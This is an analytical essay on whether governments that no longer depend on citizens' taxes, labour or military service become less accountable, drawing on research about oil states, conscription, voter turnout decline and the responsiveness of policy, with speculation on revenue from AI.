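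Later work mostly supports Andersen and Ross. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2015), a review of the field, cites an analysis that combined 29 studies and found that oil reduces democracy. Another group confirmed that oil wealth made transitions to democracy less likely between 1980 and 2007 but not between 1947 and 1979. Ross is not a neutral reviewer of this dispute, but other researchers did both studies. Good evidence also suggests that companies explore less in badly governed countries. If so, simple comparisons probably understate the harm from oil, because some autocracies have oil that nobody has found.

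Ross suggests that rulers need long periods of high revenue, not just a few good years, to build systems for distributing money and to save enough for a crisis. Income from AI might be steadier than income from oil, which would make it more useful to a ruler.

People can also regain some influence when a state can no longer rely on sources of money other than taxes. Jordan relied heavily on foreign aid and on money that its citizens sent home from abroad. When both fell in the 1980s, demands for political representation grew, and in 1989 the country held its first general election in over twenty years, though the king kept most of his power. AI might not allow even this partial recovery, since there is no obvious reason why revenue from AI would run out.

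### What happens to democracies that find oil?

When Norway discovered its first large oil field in 1969, it had had parliamentary government for 85 years, and women had been able to vote since 1913. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Qatar found oil around 1940, under monarchs who faced few formal checks. Norway is still one of the most democratic countries in the world, while ruling families still hold most of the power in the other three. Britain and the Netherlands also found large amounts of oil or gas after becoming democracies, and they remained democratic.

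Norway had accountable institutions before it had oil money, but it is a poor test of whether such institutions protect a country when the state stops needing its citizens, because its government never stopped taxing them. It puts its oil income into a fund that invests abroad, and since 2001 it has aimed to spend only the fund's expected return. Ordinary taxes, including a 25 per cent sales tax, still pay for most public spending. Norwegian politicians could have cut these taxes sharply and chose not to. This suggests that a well-run democracy can choose to keep depending on its citizens, but only if they still have incomes to tax.

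Evidence from many countries is similar. Caselli and Tesei (2016), in *Resource windfalls, political regimes and political stability*, studied changes in the world price of each country's main export. Most countries are too small to influence these prices, so a sudden rise is a bit like a natural experiment. Price rises had no effect on politics in democracies, but they made moderately autocratic countries more autocratic. In Kazakhstan, for example, the oil price doubled in the three years before the president introduced strict new rules for political parties in 2002, and the number of legal parties then fell from 19 to 8. The harshest autocracies hardly changed, perhaps because they had few freedoms left to remove.

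Researchers disagree about how oil affects the stability of democracies. According to Ross's review, some find that it makes them more stable, others find no effect, and a few find that it protects rich democracies but endangers poor ones with weak institutions. His 2001 results also suggest that oil affects rich and poor countries differently. He estimated that a country of twenty million people that discovered a field producing $10 billion of oil a year would lose 0.93 points on the ten-point democracy scale if its initial income were $800 a head, but only 0.16 if it were $8,000.

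Oil might even help democracy in very unequal countries. The political scientist Thad Dunning argues that rich people there fear democracy less if the government can pay for public services with oil revenue instead of taxes on the rich. This fits Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, in which elites mount coups to avoid redistribution. Revenue from AI could have the same effect, at least while the poor can still make themselves heard.

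Elections can also continue while accountability gets worse. In Brazil, one study found that a 10 per cent increase in federal money for a town raised the corruption detected by random audits by 10 to 12 percentage points. In towns that received more money, mayors were also more likely to win re-election and candidates for mayor were less educated. But another Brazilian study found that oil money helped mayors for only one election, perhaps because voters noticed that they were getting little for it.

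On balance, oil seems to preserve autocracy much more than it destroys democracy. This is somewhat reassuring for today's democracies, but none of the studies includes a rich democracy in which most people had stopped paying tax or working.

### Do people demand more when they pay taxes?

Comparisons between countries can't show whether taxes themselves make people more demanding. The best direct evidence comes from Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo where almost nobody had paid formal taxes. *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (Weigel, 2020) describes an experiment there in which the provincial government sent tax collectors to randomly chosen neighbourhoods. In those neighbourhoods, 11.6 per cent of property owners paid, compared with 0.1 per cent elsewhere. Residents of the taxed neighbourhoods were also about 5 percentage points, or 31 per cent, more likely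 to attend a public meeting with the government or submit an evaluation of its work.

Most people in the taxed neighbourhoods did not pay, so being asked to pay may have been enough to get some of them involved. It is hard to say how long their involvement lasted, or whether it led officials to govern better.

Ross's review describes similar evidence from an experiment in Indonesia, in which Paler (2013) varied whether 1,863 villagers in Blora district experienced public money as taxes or as a windfall. Villagers in the tax group monitored officials more closely. Survey data from fifteen African countries are consistent with this. Where income from natural resources rose, people thought the government was enforcing taxes less strictly, and their demand for democracy fell.

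These studies make Luciani's argument more believable, but they measure what people demand, which rulers can refuse. John Waterbury, a specialist on the Middle East, found little evidence that taxes had ever led to demands for accountability there. Harsh taxes caused revolts, especially in the countryside, but not pressure for democracy. Taxes probably give people a reason to demand influence, but whether they get it depends more on their ability to organise and on how much the government needs them to comply.

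### Did ending conscription weaken democracy?

If rulers extended the vote partly because they needed soldiers, citizens might have lost political influence once armies became smaller and more professional. Britain called up its last conscripts in 1960, and the United States ended the draft in 1973. Belgium, the Netherlands, France, Spain, Portugal and Italy stopped conscripting between the mid-1990s and 2005, and Germany followed in 2011.

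None of these nine countries has since abolished universal suffrage. Together they have spent almost 300 years without conscription, so if the yearly risk were much above 1 per cent, at least one of them would probably have done so by now. But rich democracies rarely collapse anyway, so nobody could tell if ending conscription had doubled the risk from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent a year.

Voting rights even expanded in some ways. Britain lowered the voting age from 21 to 18 in 1969, nine years after it stopped conscripting people. The United States did the same in 1971, and supporters of the change argued that anyone old enough to be drafted was old enough to vote. The draft ended two years later, but eighteen-year-olds kept the vote. A right may therefore outlast the need that helped to create it, so hysteresis can work in people's favour.

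Social spending didn't shrink either, and in the OECD countries it rose from about 15 per cent of national product in 1980 to about 20 per cent in 2019. This counts against the idea that governments stopped looking after people once they no longer needed them as soldiers. It doesn't prove that governments became more generous, since spending rose partly because populations aged and needed more pensions and health care.

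It is more plausible that taxes on the rich would fall once a state stopped needing soldiers. *Taxing the Rich* (Scheve and Stasavage, 2016) argues that governments raised these taxes during the world wars because it seemed unfair to conscript ordinary men while the wealthy made money. The top US income tax rate was 94 per cent at the end of the Second World War and 28 per cent by 1988. But the timing of tax cuts doesn't match the end of conscription very well. Britain kept its top rate at 75 per cent or more until 1979, nearly twenty years after the last call-up, and Sweden cut its top rates in 1991 but didn't suspend conscription until 2010.

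All these governments still needed their citizens' work and taxes, and their professional armies still consisted of citizens. They could also expect to need conscripts again. Lithuania brought back conscription in 2015 and Sweden in 2017, after Russia attacked Ukraine. The test is therefore evidence that democracies can lose one kind of dependence on their citizens without obvious harm. It is much weaker evidence about losing all of them, especially if automated forces meant governments would never need conscripts again.

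### How well does oil predict the effects of AI revenue?

Kulveit and colleagues use rentier states to illustrate what might happen if governments came to rely on taxes from AI profits. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) make the same comparison in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, where they propose taxing the use of AI models per token (a small piece of text, and the unit in which AI companies usually bill). They write that most citizens of states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in "abject poverty".

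This is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. National product per person is about $30,000 in Saudi Arabia and about $20,000 in Oman, and both states give their citizens free schooling and health care. Averages can hide poverty, and some Saudi citizens are poor, but Ross's review says there is little doubt that oil has made the country far richer than it would otherwise be. Most Venezuelans did fall into poverty in the 2010s, but the country's oil income was collapsing at the time, so this is weak evidence of what a government does when it has plenty of money and doesn't need its people.

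The mistake matters because the Gulf states are evidence for relative disempowerment, not absolute disempowerment. If anything, they are evidence against the idea that a state will let its citizens starve as soon as it no longer needs their taxes.

Even with oil revenue, Gulf rulers still have to worry about their citizens. When uprisings spread through the Arab world in 2011, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion of extra spending on housing, jobs and benefits. Oil states also need people to run ministries and serve in the army and police. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even totalitarian states have needed human security staff. Oil has therefore never completely removed the influence citizens have because the state needs them. A state that also used AI for these jobs could be much less generous.

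Foreign workers in the Gulf are a harder case for the theory. They make up well over four fifths of the population in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, and both economies would stop without them. Yet they have almost no political influence, and many live far worse than the citizens whose work the state needs less. Governments can deport those who strike and recruit replacements, which leaves foreign workers about as powerless as the peasants of earlier centuries.

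The effect also depends on who receives the money. Andersen and Ross argue that oil protected autocrats only after governments took the profits from foreign companies. A study of five former Soviet republics likewise found that oil weakened state institutions only where the government dominated the industry. If private companies kept most of the profits from AI, governments might still depend on ordinary taxpayers for a while, though the companies could become very powerful. Heavy taxes on AI or public ownership would spread the benefits more widely but could also turn the state into a rentier. Norway has managed its oil revenue well, but many autocracies have used theirs to stay in power.

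A token tax has the same weakness. Irwin and colleagues want governments to introduce it early, before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. The tax could replace some of the lost revenue from taxes on wages, but it would not by itself make governments need their citizens again, and it might reduce the pressure to find another way of giving them influence.

How people pay might also matter. Companies would pay the token tax, and consumers would notice at most a slightly higher price for AI services. In Kananga, collectors went door to door asking people for money. If people pay attention to their government because they are asked for money, a yearly bill sent to every adult might make the government more accountable than a token tax that raised the same amount.

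## Why has voter turnout fallen, and does it recover?

Voting is the main way most people explicitly influence their government, and they do it less than they used to. *The Generational and Institutional Sources of the Global Decline in Voter Turnout* (Kostelka and Blais, 2021) uses data on 1,421 democratic elections in 116 countries between 1945 and 2017. Average turnout in national elections fell from over 77 per cent of registered voters in the late 1960s to 67 per cent after 2010.

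This decline resembles gradual disempowerment in that it happened in small steps and nobody seized power. But the people who stopped voting kept the right to vote, so they could in principle regain their influence at the next election.

Turnout fell just as much in the 20 countries that held elections throughout the period, so the spread of democracy to countries where fewer people vote doesn't explain the fall. The decline was slow at first, and someone looking at the figures in 1985 could easily have missed it. When Kostelka and Blais compared each country with itself, they found that turnout was only about 1.4 percentage points lower in the 1980s than in the 1960s, but had dropped another 6.5 points by the 2000s.

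### Two ways of counting

In a second series, average turnout worldwide fell from 65.2 per cent in 2008 to 55.5 per cent in 2023, about as large a fall as Kostelka and Blais found, in a third of the time. The figures come from *Credibility of elections under threat worldwide* (2024), a statement by International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that promotes democracy. The organisation's *The Global State of Democracy 2024* (2024) presents the fall as one sign of growing threats to the quality of elections, which appear in every region but vary in form and degree.

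Kostelka and Blais measure turnout as a share of registered voters, while International IDEA measures it as a share of everyone old enough to vote, including foreigners and people who never registered. In a country with 100 adults, of whom 80 are registered and 56 vote, turnout is 70 per cent by the first measure and 56 per cent by the second. If ten adult foreigners without voting rights then move in and the same 56 people vote, the first figure stays at 70 per cent and the second falls to 51.

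Changes to the electoral roll can also distort turnout figures. In 2009 about 7.3 million Chileans voted for president, out of 8.3 million who had chosen to register. Chile then began to register all adults automatically and made voting voluntary. In 2013 about 6.7 million people voted, out of 13.6 million on the roll. Turnout of registered voters fell from 88 to 49 per cent, but the number of people voting fell by only 8 per cent.

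Kostelka and Blais also left out undemocratic elections, whereas International IDEA's average is global. Different countries vote each year, so part of the fall between 2008 and 2023 may come from which countries held elections in those two years. The slower decline is probably the better guide to the trend in democracies.

More recent figures don't suggest a collapse. The Loop's *2024 elections* puts average turnout in that year's parliamentary elections at 66.9 per cent in democracies and 61.4 per cent in autocracies. If these are shares of registered voters, as seems likely, turnout in democracies was about the same as at the end of Kostelka and Blais's data. The highest figure was 98.2 per cent in Rwanda, where elections are neither free nor fair, so high turnout doesn't always mean people have much influence.

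### Affluent generations and frequent elections

Kostelka and Blais think the main reason for the decline is that people who grow up in a rich society are less likely to see voting as a duty. They call a generation affluent if it was born after national income per person reached $12,000 (in 2011 prices), Britain's level in 1960. The United States reached this level in 1941, and most of western Europe in the 1960s or 1970s. A child from a poor family in a rich country still belongs to an affluent generation. Within a country, though, richer people vote more.

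Kostelka and Blais tested the idea on individuals using 314,071 survey responses. In the international data, after allowing for age, people from affluent generations had a 62 per cent chance of voting, compared with 68 per cent for older generations. The gap was 3.1 percentage points in the United States, 7.6 in Britain and 8.5 in Canada. They also tried other income thresholds, from $6,000 to $18,000, and the gap was widest at $12,000.

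This is good evidence that generations differ, but weaker evidence that affluence caused the difference. Much else changed for people born around 1960, including the spread of television and the decline of churchgoing. But income thresholds predicted voting better than generational labels such as "baby boomer", which use the same birth years in every country. That counts against explanations based on events that reached all countries at once.

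The second cause is that people now have more elections to vote in. The average European Union country had 4.1 elected institutions in the 1960s and 5.4 in the 2010s. French citizens could vote about three times in the three years before the 1978 parliamentary election, and nine times in the three years before the 2017 one. Some voters may feel they have done their duty after the first few. Parties must also spread their money and volunteers more thinly, and each vote decides less.

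Voter turnout in 18 countries fell by 8 percentage points between the 1960s and the 2010s. The table shows how much of this decline Kostelka and Blais attribute to each cause.

| Cause | Lower estimate (points) | Higher estimate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Affluent generations | 2.9 | 4.5 |
| More elected institutions and fewer joint elections | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Changes in party competition | 0.5 | 1.0 |
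| Unexplained | 3.2 | 0.8 |

The lower estimate controls for anything else that changed across all the countries from decade to decade, which may hide some of the real effect. The higher one doesn't, so it may include the effects of other trends. Kostelka and Blais wrote in The Conversation that generational change explains 56 per cent of the decline and more frequent elections 21 per cent, but those shares match only the higher estimate. The lower one implies about 36 and 18 per cent.

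Neither cause involves a government that stopped needing its people. If the main explanation is right, prosperity made people use their influence less, which fits relative disempowerment. Rapid growth from AI could then reduce turnout further by making more countries affluent. But more frequent elections also gave people more chances to exert influence. If turnout in France had fallen from 80 to 50 per cent while the number of elections rose from three to nine, the average citizen would have voted 4.5 times instead of 2.4.

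In new democracies, part of the decline is a return to normal. *Does Democratic Consolidation Lead to a Decline in Voter Turnout?* (Kostelka 2017) found that turnout in the first free elections is unusually high when an opposition movement has brought down the old regime. It drops as the excitement fades. Counting this drop as lost influence would exaggerate the problem.

### Are non-voters discontented?

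Kostelka and Blais reject the common explanation that turnout fell because citizens were fed up with politics. Earlier research found little sign that satisfaction with democracy declined over the decades when turnout fell. Anger can also lead people to vote, and one study found lower turnout where people were more satisfied. In surveys of the same people before and after an election, satisfaction beforehand didn't predict who would vote. Voters were more satisfied afterwards, partly because many of them had backed the winning side.

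These findings make general discontent an unlikely cause, but people can feel powerless without being dissatisfied. Kostelka and Blais cite a 2013 study by Blais and Rubenson, who found that people born after 1960 voted less than their elders in a group of established democracies. The difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for people's sense of duty and their belief that politicians respond to people like them. Both were weaker in the younger generation. So some people may have stopped voting because they thought they had already lost their influence, whether or not they were right.

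Kostelka and Blais also found no clear effect on turnout from globalisation, shrinking trade unions and parties, a lower voting age or income inequality. Their estimate for inequality is imprecise. A rise of 0.05 in the Gini index, which runs from 0 (complete equality) to 1, would lower turnout by about 1.2 percentage points, but the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 3 points to a rise of half a point.

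### Does automation keep people from voting?

Kostelka and Blais did not test automation as a cause. Their results leave at most about 3 points of the 8-point decline unexplained, and automation could account for only some of those, since other causes must also have contributed. However, turnout in Europe has fallen most among less educated people, whose jobs have often been the easiest to automate, so the effects of automation and generational change may be hard to separate.

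The best-known research on automation is about how people vote. *The "Losers of Automation"* (Im, Mayer and colleagues, 2019) found that western Europeans whose jobs were at high risk of automation were more likely to support the radical right, especially if they were only just getting by. *Individual Vulnerability to Industrial Robot Adoption Increases Support for the Radical Right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) reached a similar conclusion using data on robots in 13 western European countries. It also found that more exposed people were less satisfied with their government and felt less able to influence politics. *Engaged Robots, Disengaged Workers* (González-Rostani, 2024) argues that automation leads to political apathy.

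These findings could all be true if automation drives some workers towards protest parties and others away from politics. Protest voting is still explicit influence, and a government may find it harder to ignore than abstention. But industrial robots mostly replaced factory workers, who often had unions and parties to speak for them. Office workers who lose their jobs to AI may react differently.

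The surveys that Kostelka and Blais used give a rough idea of how losing a job might affect someone's chance of voting. If a person of average income had a 65 per cent chance of voting, a similar person in the poorest fifth of the population would have about a 56 per cent chance. If a union member had a 65 per cent chance, a similar non-member would have about a 60 per cent chance. But these figures compare different people, and someone who has voted for thirty years may well keep voting after losing a job.

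### How long does a decline last?

People settle into voting or not voting by their late twenties, so turnout changes mainly as older generations die and younger ones replace them. In the 18 countries above, affluent generations made up none of the electorate in the 1960s and 44 per cent in the 2010s. In one of Kostelka and Blais's models, turnout is 6.82 points lower when these generations make up the whole electorate than when they make up none of it. On that estimate, their rise to 44 per cent accounts for a fall of 0.44 × 6.82 = 3.0 points, and replacing the rest of the electorate would lower turnout by another 3.8 unless something offset this.

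A simple example shows how slowly this works. Imagine an electorate aged 18 to 77, with equal numbers at every age, in which everyone starts with a 78 per cent chance of voting. From year 0, each new group of eighteen-year-olds has a 71 per cent chance and keeps it for life. New voters replace one sixtieth of the electorate each year, so turnout falls by about 0.12 percentage points a year, or less than half a point between elections held every four years. Suppose the cause of the decline disappears in year 30, and new voters again have a 78 per cent chance.

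| Year | Turnout if the cause remains (%) | Turnout if the cause ends in year 30 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.0 | 78.0 |
| 15 | 76.3 | 76.3 |
| 30 | 74.5 | 74.5 |
| 45 | 72.8 | 74.5 |
| 60 | 71.0 | 74.5 |
| 75 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| 90 | 71.0 | 78.0 |

Turnout doesn't recover for thirty years after the cause has gone, because the people dying are still from the older generations, who vote more. It rises only when the less active generations begin to die. An observer in year 55 might wrongly conclude that the loss was permanent.

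The example assumes that people keep the same chance of voting for life. They might if voting is a habit, but this is hard to test because people who vote regularly may simply care more about politics. Gerber, Green and Shachar (2003), in *Voting May Be Habit-Forming*, dealt with this by choosing at random whom to encourage to vote. Their experiment covered 25,200 registered voters in New Haven, Connecticut, before the 1998 election. Canvassers visited some, and others received postcards.

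The visits raised turnout by 3 percentage points in 1998 and by 1.1 points in the city election a year later, according to *Voting and Habit Formation in the United States*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials. The researchers estimated that people whom the campaign had persuaded to vote in 1998 had a 63.3 per cent chance of voting in 1999, compared with 16.6 per cent for similar people who had not voted in 1998. Some of this difference is probably due to chance, because the effect of sending three postcards grew from 1.5 points in 1998 to 1.9 points in 1999, and a habit can't keep more people voting than the postcards originally persuaded.

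*Is Voting Habit Forming?* (Coppock and Green, 2016) used the voting records of millions of people in 17 American states to compare those who turned 18 just before an election with those who turned 18 just after it and so couldn't vote. Voting in 2008 raised the chance of voting in 2012 by about 12 percentage points. The effect of a first vote hardly faded over periods of up to twenty years. *Measuring the Habit-forming Effects of Voting* (Coppock and Green, 2015), a summary for a general audience, gives an average effect of about 10 percentage points.

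Habits acquired later may be narrower and fade sooner. Coppock and Green also followed registered voters in Michigan who had received letters before a primary in August 2006, some of which threatened to tell neighbours whether the recipient had voted. Voting in that primary raised turnout by 13.5 points in the August 2008 primary and by 8.9 points in the primary four years later. It had no clear effect on turnout in general elections after 2006.

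Being shut out of elections when young can also lower turnout later in life. Coppock and Green cite research finding that American women who reached adulthood before women gained the vote in 1920 voted less than other women long afterwards.

Habit makes a decline last longer but doesn't create a trap like the one in Battu's model, where lost skills lead to further losses. For turnout to work like that, each vote missed at one election would have to cause about one more missed vote at every later election. The measured effect is about a tenth as large. If a dull election kept an extra 100 eighteen-year-olds at home, about ten fewer of them would vote next time, and the other ninety votes would return as soon as elections became interesting again.

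### What brings voters back?

The fastest way to raise turnout is to make voting compulsory. This adds roughly 15 to 18 percentage points on average when the state penalises people who don't vote, and 8 to 10 when it doesn't. Kostelka and Blais found no long-term decline in countries that enforce compulsory voting, but turnout can still fall where the law isn't enforced. In Greece, it fell by about 20 points between the 1990s and 2017, after the state stopped enforcing the law. The size of the fine seems to matter less than whether the state can collect it.

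Chile had compulsory voting until 2012, according to International IDEA, and restored it in 2022. Morales, Herrera and Pérez-Cosgaya (2025) used official records of every registered voter from 2012 to 2023 in *Electoral Turnout of Non-Citizens Under Voluntary and Compulsory Voting*. Citizens' turnout averaged 44.7 per cent while voting was voluntary and 86.3 per cent once it was compulsory again, with fines of $32 to $200. Among foreign residents, who can vote in Chile after five years, turnout rose from 17.1 to 60 per cent. The effect has lasted so far. First-round turnout in the presidential election was 85.3 per cent in 2025, up from 47.3 per cent in 2021, according to International IDEA's *General elections are held; José Antonio Kast wins presidency* (2025).

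Chile's compulsory voting law raised turnout the first time it applied, even though many young Chileans had reached voting age during the decade of voluntary voting and had never got into the habit.

However, making people vote doesn't seem to create much of a habit. The Netherlands abolished compulsory voting in 1970, after more than fifty years, and turnout fell from 95 per cent in 1967 to 79 per cent in 1971. *Abolishing Compulsory Voting* (Hooghe and Stiers, 2025) reports that turnout fell by almost 26 percentage points when the Belgian region of Flanders dropped compulsory voting for local elections in 2024. It found no sign that less educated people were especially likely to stop voting.

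Dutch turnout has recovered from its 1998 low but has never returned to its 1977 level. Van Baal and Schmeets, in *More political awareness in 2002*, describe a decline after 1977 to 73 per cent in 1998, followed by a rise to 79 per cent in 2002 and 80 per cent in 2003. The 2002 election was unusually dramatic, with a new anti-immigration party rising fast and its leader assassinated nine days before the vote. In 2023 turnout was still about 78 per cent.

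Turnout has risen again in other countries when more seemed to be at stake. The table gives turnout as a share of registered voters, except in the United States, where it is a share of citizens eligible to vote.

| Election | Low point | Later high |
|---|---|---|
| United States, president | 52% (1996) | 66% (2020) |
| Germany, parliament | 71% (2009) | 83% (2025) |
| France, parliament, first round | 48% (2022) | 67% (2024) |
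| Poland, parliament | 41% (2005) | 74% (2023) |

American turnout in 2020, when Donald Trump was seeking re-election, was the highest in 120 years, although easier postal voting during the pandemic probably helped. In Germany and France, the far right was close to its best result or to power. Polish voters removed a government that had spent eight years weakening the courts and public media, and turnout in Hungary reached 79 per cent in 2026. French turnout rose by 19 points in two years, far too quickly for generational replacement to explain.

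These cases were chosen because turnout rose, so they are not a fair sample. In Britain turnout fell from 67 per cent in 2019 to 60 per cent in 2024, although the government changed hands. In Japan it stayed below 60 per cent at every lower-house election from 2012 to 2024. High stakes can bring voters back, but such stakes may not arise, or people may not notice them in time.

Governments could also hold more elections on the same day. In Kostelka and Blais's data, turnout is about 10 points higher when a country elects its president and parliament together, so combining these elections could offset as much as the whole decline since the 1960s in some countries. It wouldn't take away anyone's vote or require fines.

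The decline in turnout has therefore been gradual and persistent, but reversible. A new law or an election that frightened voters has reversed decades of decline within a few years, without a generation's values having to change first. But both remedies depend on elections that still matter. Chile's parliament could restore compulsory voting because it controlled the law, and Polish voters had a reason to turn out because the government would leave office if it lost. If AI allowed a government to ignore election results, fines for not voting might still keep turnout high, but they wouldn't restore voters' influence.

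## Does lower participation weaken citizens' control over policy?

A fall in turnout could weaken citizens' control over policy by giving politicians less to fear from voters in general, or by leading them to pay less attention to the kinds of people who have stopped voting. Neither need happen, because a government that could lose office by a few thousand votes has to worry about those votes whether turnout is 50 or 90 per cent, and non-voters may want much the same policies as everyone else.

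### What an office-holder stands to lose

*The Control of Politicians* (Barro, 1973) set out an early economic model of how elections restrain people in office. Politicians in the model act in their own interest. They can overpay a company for public works and get part of the money back, perhaps as campaign contributions or the promise of a job, so they want to spend more than the public does. Voters can threaten to remove anyone who overspends, but Barro concluded that this works only partly, even when many rivals are competing for office. How well it works depends on how much politicians can gain from such deals, what their salary is and how often they face an election.

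Let *g* be the private gain from misbehaving, *V* the value of another term, and *d* the amount by which good behaviour raises the chance of re-election. An office-holder gives up the gain if

*V* × *d* > *g*.

If the gain is worth 10 and another term is worth 50, *d* has to be more than 0.2 to deter a politician from taking the money. A politician who has a 70 per cent chance of re-election after behaving well and a 50 per cent chance after taking the money would expect to do equally well either way.

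Turnout does not appear in this condition, so citizens can have no control over an office-holder when everyone votes and some control when few do. Suppose that everyone votes, but purely out of party loyalty, so that the office-holder has a 60 per cent chance of re-election either way. Then *d* is zero, and the election gives the office-holder no reason to refuse the money. Now suppose that only 30 per cent vote, but they watch closely, and misbehaving cuts the chance of re-election from 70 to 30 per cent. The expected loss is 50 × 0.4 = 20, twice the gain, so the office-holder does better to refuse.

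Real voters can't see most of what politicians do. Ferejohn (1986), in *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, assumed that voters see only results, which depend on luck as well as effort, and re-elect anyone whose results are good enough. Suppose that conditions vary evenly between 0 (hopeless) and 1 (ideal), that results equal effort multiplied by conditions, and that another term is worth 50 units of effort to the office-holder. If voters demand a result of 25, the office-holder will make the effort when conditions are at least 0.5 and otherwise do nothing, so voters get 12.5 on average. If they demand 40, the office-holder gives up four times out of five and the average falls to 8. If they demand only 10, the average is also 8, so very strict voters can do as badly as very lenient ones.

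Ferejohn thought that voters should set the same standard in every term. Gieczewski and Li (2023), in *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, a comment on the original article, found an error in its mathematics. Voters do better if they become more lenient over time, because the prospect of a secure job later makes a politician work harder at the start. In one example, the best rule gives a new office-holder a 50 per cent chance of re-election, rising towards 68 per cent in later terms. Voters may therefore still control politicians who keep winning easily.

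Divided voters can lose control of the government completely, even if all of them vote. Imagine three towns that each demand 10 from the government. The office-holder needs the votes of only two, so the third gets nothing unless it asks for less, say 9. That leaves out one of the others, which must ask for 8, and the towns keep undercutting each other until they demand nothing. Ferejohn's solution is for voters to judge the government by how the whole country is doing rather than by what they get themselves.

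Some of the best evidence that the threat of losing office restrains politicians comes from Brazil. Ferraz and Finan (2011), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, found that mayors who could run again misused 27 per cent less public money than mayors who had reached their term limit. The difference had little to do with turnout, since voting was compulsory for both groups' electorates.

### When more people vote, does policy change?

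Very large changes in who votes have clearly changed policy. *Voting Rules, Turnout, and Economic Policies* (Cantoni, Pons and Schäfer, 2024) reviews the evidence. The US Voting Rights Act of 1965 removed literacy tests and other barriers that had kept Black southerners from voting. Black residents then received a larger share of public spending, and one study estimates that the law narrowed the earnings gap between Black and white Americans by about 6.5 percentage points. After American women gained the vote, local governments spent more on public health and fewer children died. In Brazil, voting machines that showed candidates' photographs helped less educated people cast valid votes, and public health spending rose. Turnout hardly changed, because these people had already been going to the polls but spoiling their ballots by mistake.

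Compulsory voting is more relevant here because it affects people who already have the right to vote. The two best-known studies of its effect on policy disagree.

Australian states made voting compulsory at different times between 1914 and 1941. Before then, wealthy Australians voted at much higher rates than the working class. Fowler (2013), in *Electoral and Policy Consequences of Voter Turnout*, found that compulsory voting raised turnout by 24 percentage points and the Labor Party's share of votes and seats by 7 to 10 points. Pension spending also rose compared with other rich countries, although this evidence is weaker because it concerns only one country's reform.

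Austria's nine states also changed their compulsory voting rules at different times. *Compulsory Voting, Turnout, and Government Spending* (Hoffman, León and Lombardi, 2015) studied elections there from 1949 to 2010. Compulsory voting raised turnout from about 80 to 90 per cent of registered voters, even though the authorities rarely fined anyone. But it had no clear effect on how much the states spent, what they spent it on or which parties won.

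Part of the difference comes from the share of voters who are new. When turnout rises from 80 to 90 per cent, one voter in nine is new. If the new voters were 20 points more likely than the others to support a party, its share of the vote would rise by only 2.2 points. In Australia, if turnout rose from 67 to 91 per cent, about a quarter of voters were new. To produce Fowler's result, they would have had to be about 27 to 38 points more likely than the others to support Labor.

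The new voters in Austria also seem to have had less distinctive preferences. In surveys, compulsory voting raised turnout by about 15 percentage points among people with no party preference, but only 3 or 4 among those who favoured one of the main parties. People without strong views may vote much like everyone else, or may not reward a party for doing what they want. Austrian states also had limited room to respond, because the federal government collected over 95 per cent of taxes. The two studies are compatible if turnout affects policy mainly when the new voters are numerous and want something different from existing voters.

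Higher turnout doesn't always help the poor. Hoffman and colleagues cite research on Switzerland, where postal voting raised turnout but lowered welfare spending, perhaps because the new voters knew less about politics and were more easily swayed by advertising. Yet compulsory voting in one Swiss canton increased support for left-wing positions in referendums. *Masking turnout inequality*, by Contreras Aguirre and Morales, compares a voluntary referendum in Chile in 2020 with a compulsory one in 2022. Compulsory voting reduced the turnout gap between social classes but led to more invalid votes. The left did not obviously benefit, since 62 per cent of voters in 2022 rejected a draft constitution that would have greatly expanded social rights.

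Cantoni and colleagues add that less-informed voters may weaken accountability, because politicians have less reason to work hard if few voters will notice. But people may learn more once they take part. In an experiment that offered people money to vote in a city election, those who received the offer became better informed about what was on the ballot.

Cantoni and colleagues found almost no good evidence on how smaller changes in turnout affect policy. These effects are hard to study, partly because turnout often varies between counties while states set the policies. But the same arithmetic gives a rough idea of what the decline in turnout since the 1960s could have done. If turnout falls from 77 to 67 per cent of registered voters, and the people who stop voting are 20 percentage points more likely to support redistribution than those who keep voting, support among voters drops by 2.6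 points. That could decide a close election but would hardly let a government ignore public opinion. The effect would be larger if politicians also began to neglect groups they expected not to vote.

### Do governments listen only to the rich?

Some research suggests that most citizens had little control to lose. Gilens and Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a particular change in national policy. For each change, they estimated public support at the middle of the income scale and at the 90th percentile, as well as where major interest groups stood. They then checked whether the change happened within four years.

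Gilens and Page found that policy changes were more likely to happen when more middle-income people supported them, but this link almost disappeared once the analysis accounted for the views of affluent people and interest groups. When one in five affluent people supported a change, it happened about 18 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent when four in five did.

Critics replied that the rich and the middle class mostly want the same things. Winship's *There Are Really Few Disagreements Between Classes* notes that the correlation between their views was 0.78, out of a maximum of 1. Gilens and Page had noted the similarity, but the press almost entirely ignored it, according to Washington Monthly's *To influence policy you have to be more than rich* (2016). Branham, Soroka and Wlezien reanalysed the data in *When do the Rich Win?* and found that majorities of the two groups agreed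 on about nine questions in ten. On the 185 questions where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53 per cent of the time and the middle class 47 per cent.

Gilens and Page answered that people who get what they want only because the rich also want it have "democracy by coincidence". This is a fair point, and it matters for gradual disempowerment because citizens could be content with policy for decades without influencing it. They would discover their lack of influence only when their interests diverged from those of the powerful. AI might cause this, for instance if the rich came to live almost entirely on income from machines and everyone else on benefits.

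On some subjects, poor people disagree with the rich more than the middle class does. According to *Who Gets Represented?* (2011), edited by Peter Enns and Christopher Wlezien, income makes little difference to people's views on crime or the environment. On welfare spending, however, high- and low-income groups differ by more than thirty points, and the middle-income group's views are closer to those of the high-income group.

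Enns reopened the dispute in 2026 in an exchange with the statistician Andrew Gelman, *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires …”?* Enns argued that Gilens's original result came from studying only questions on which income groups disagreed. This can produce Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in each part of the data disappears when researchers combine the parts. The invented numbers below show how.

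| Who likes the proposals more | Support among the poor | Support among the rich | Share that become law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rich | 40% | 60% | 35% |
| The rich | 60% | 80% | 45% |
| The poor | 60% | 40% | 25% |
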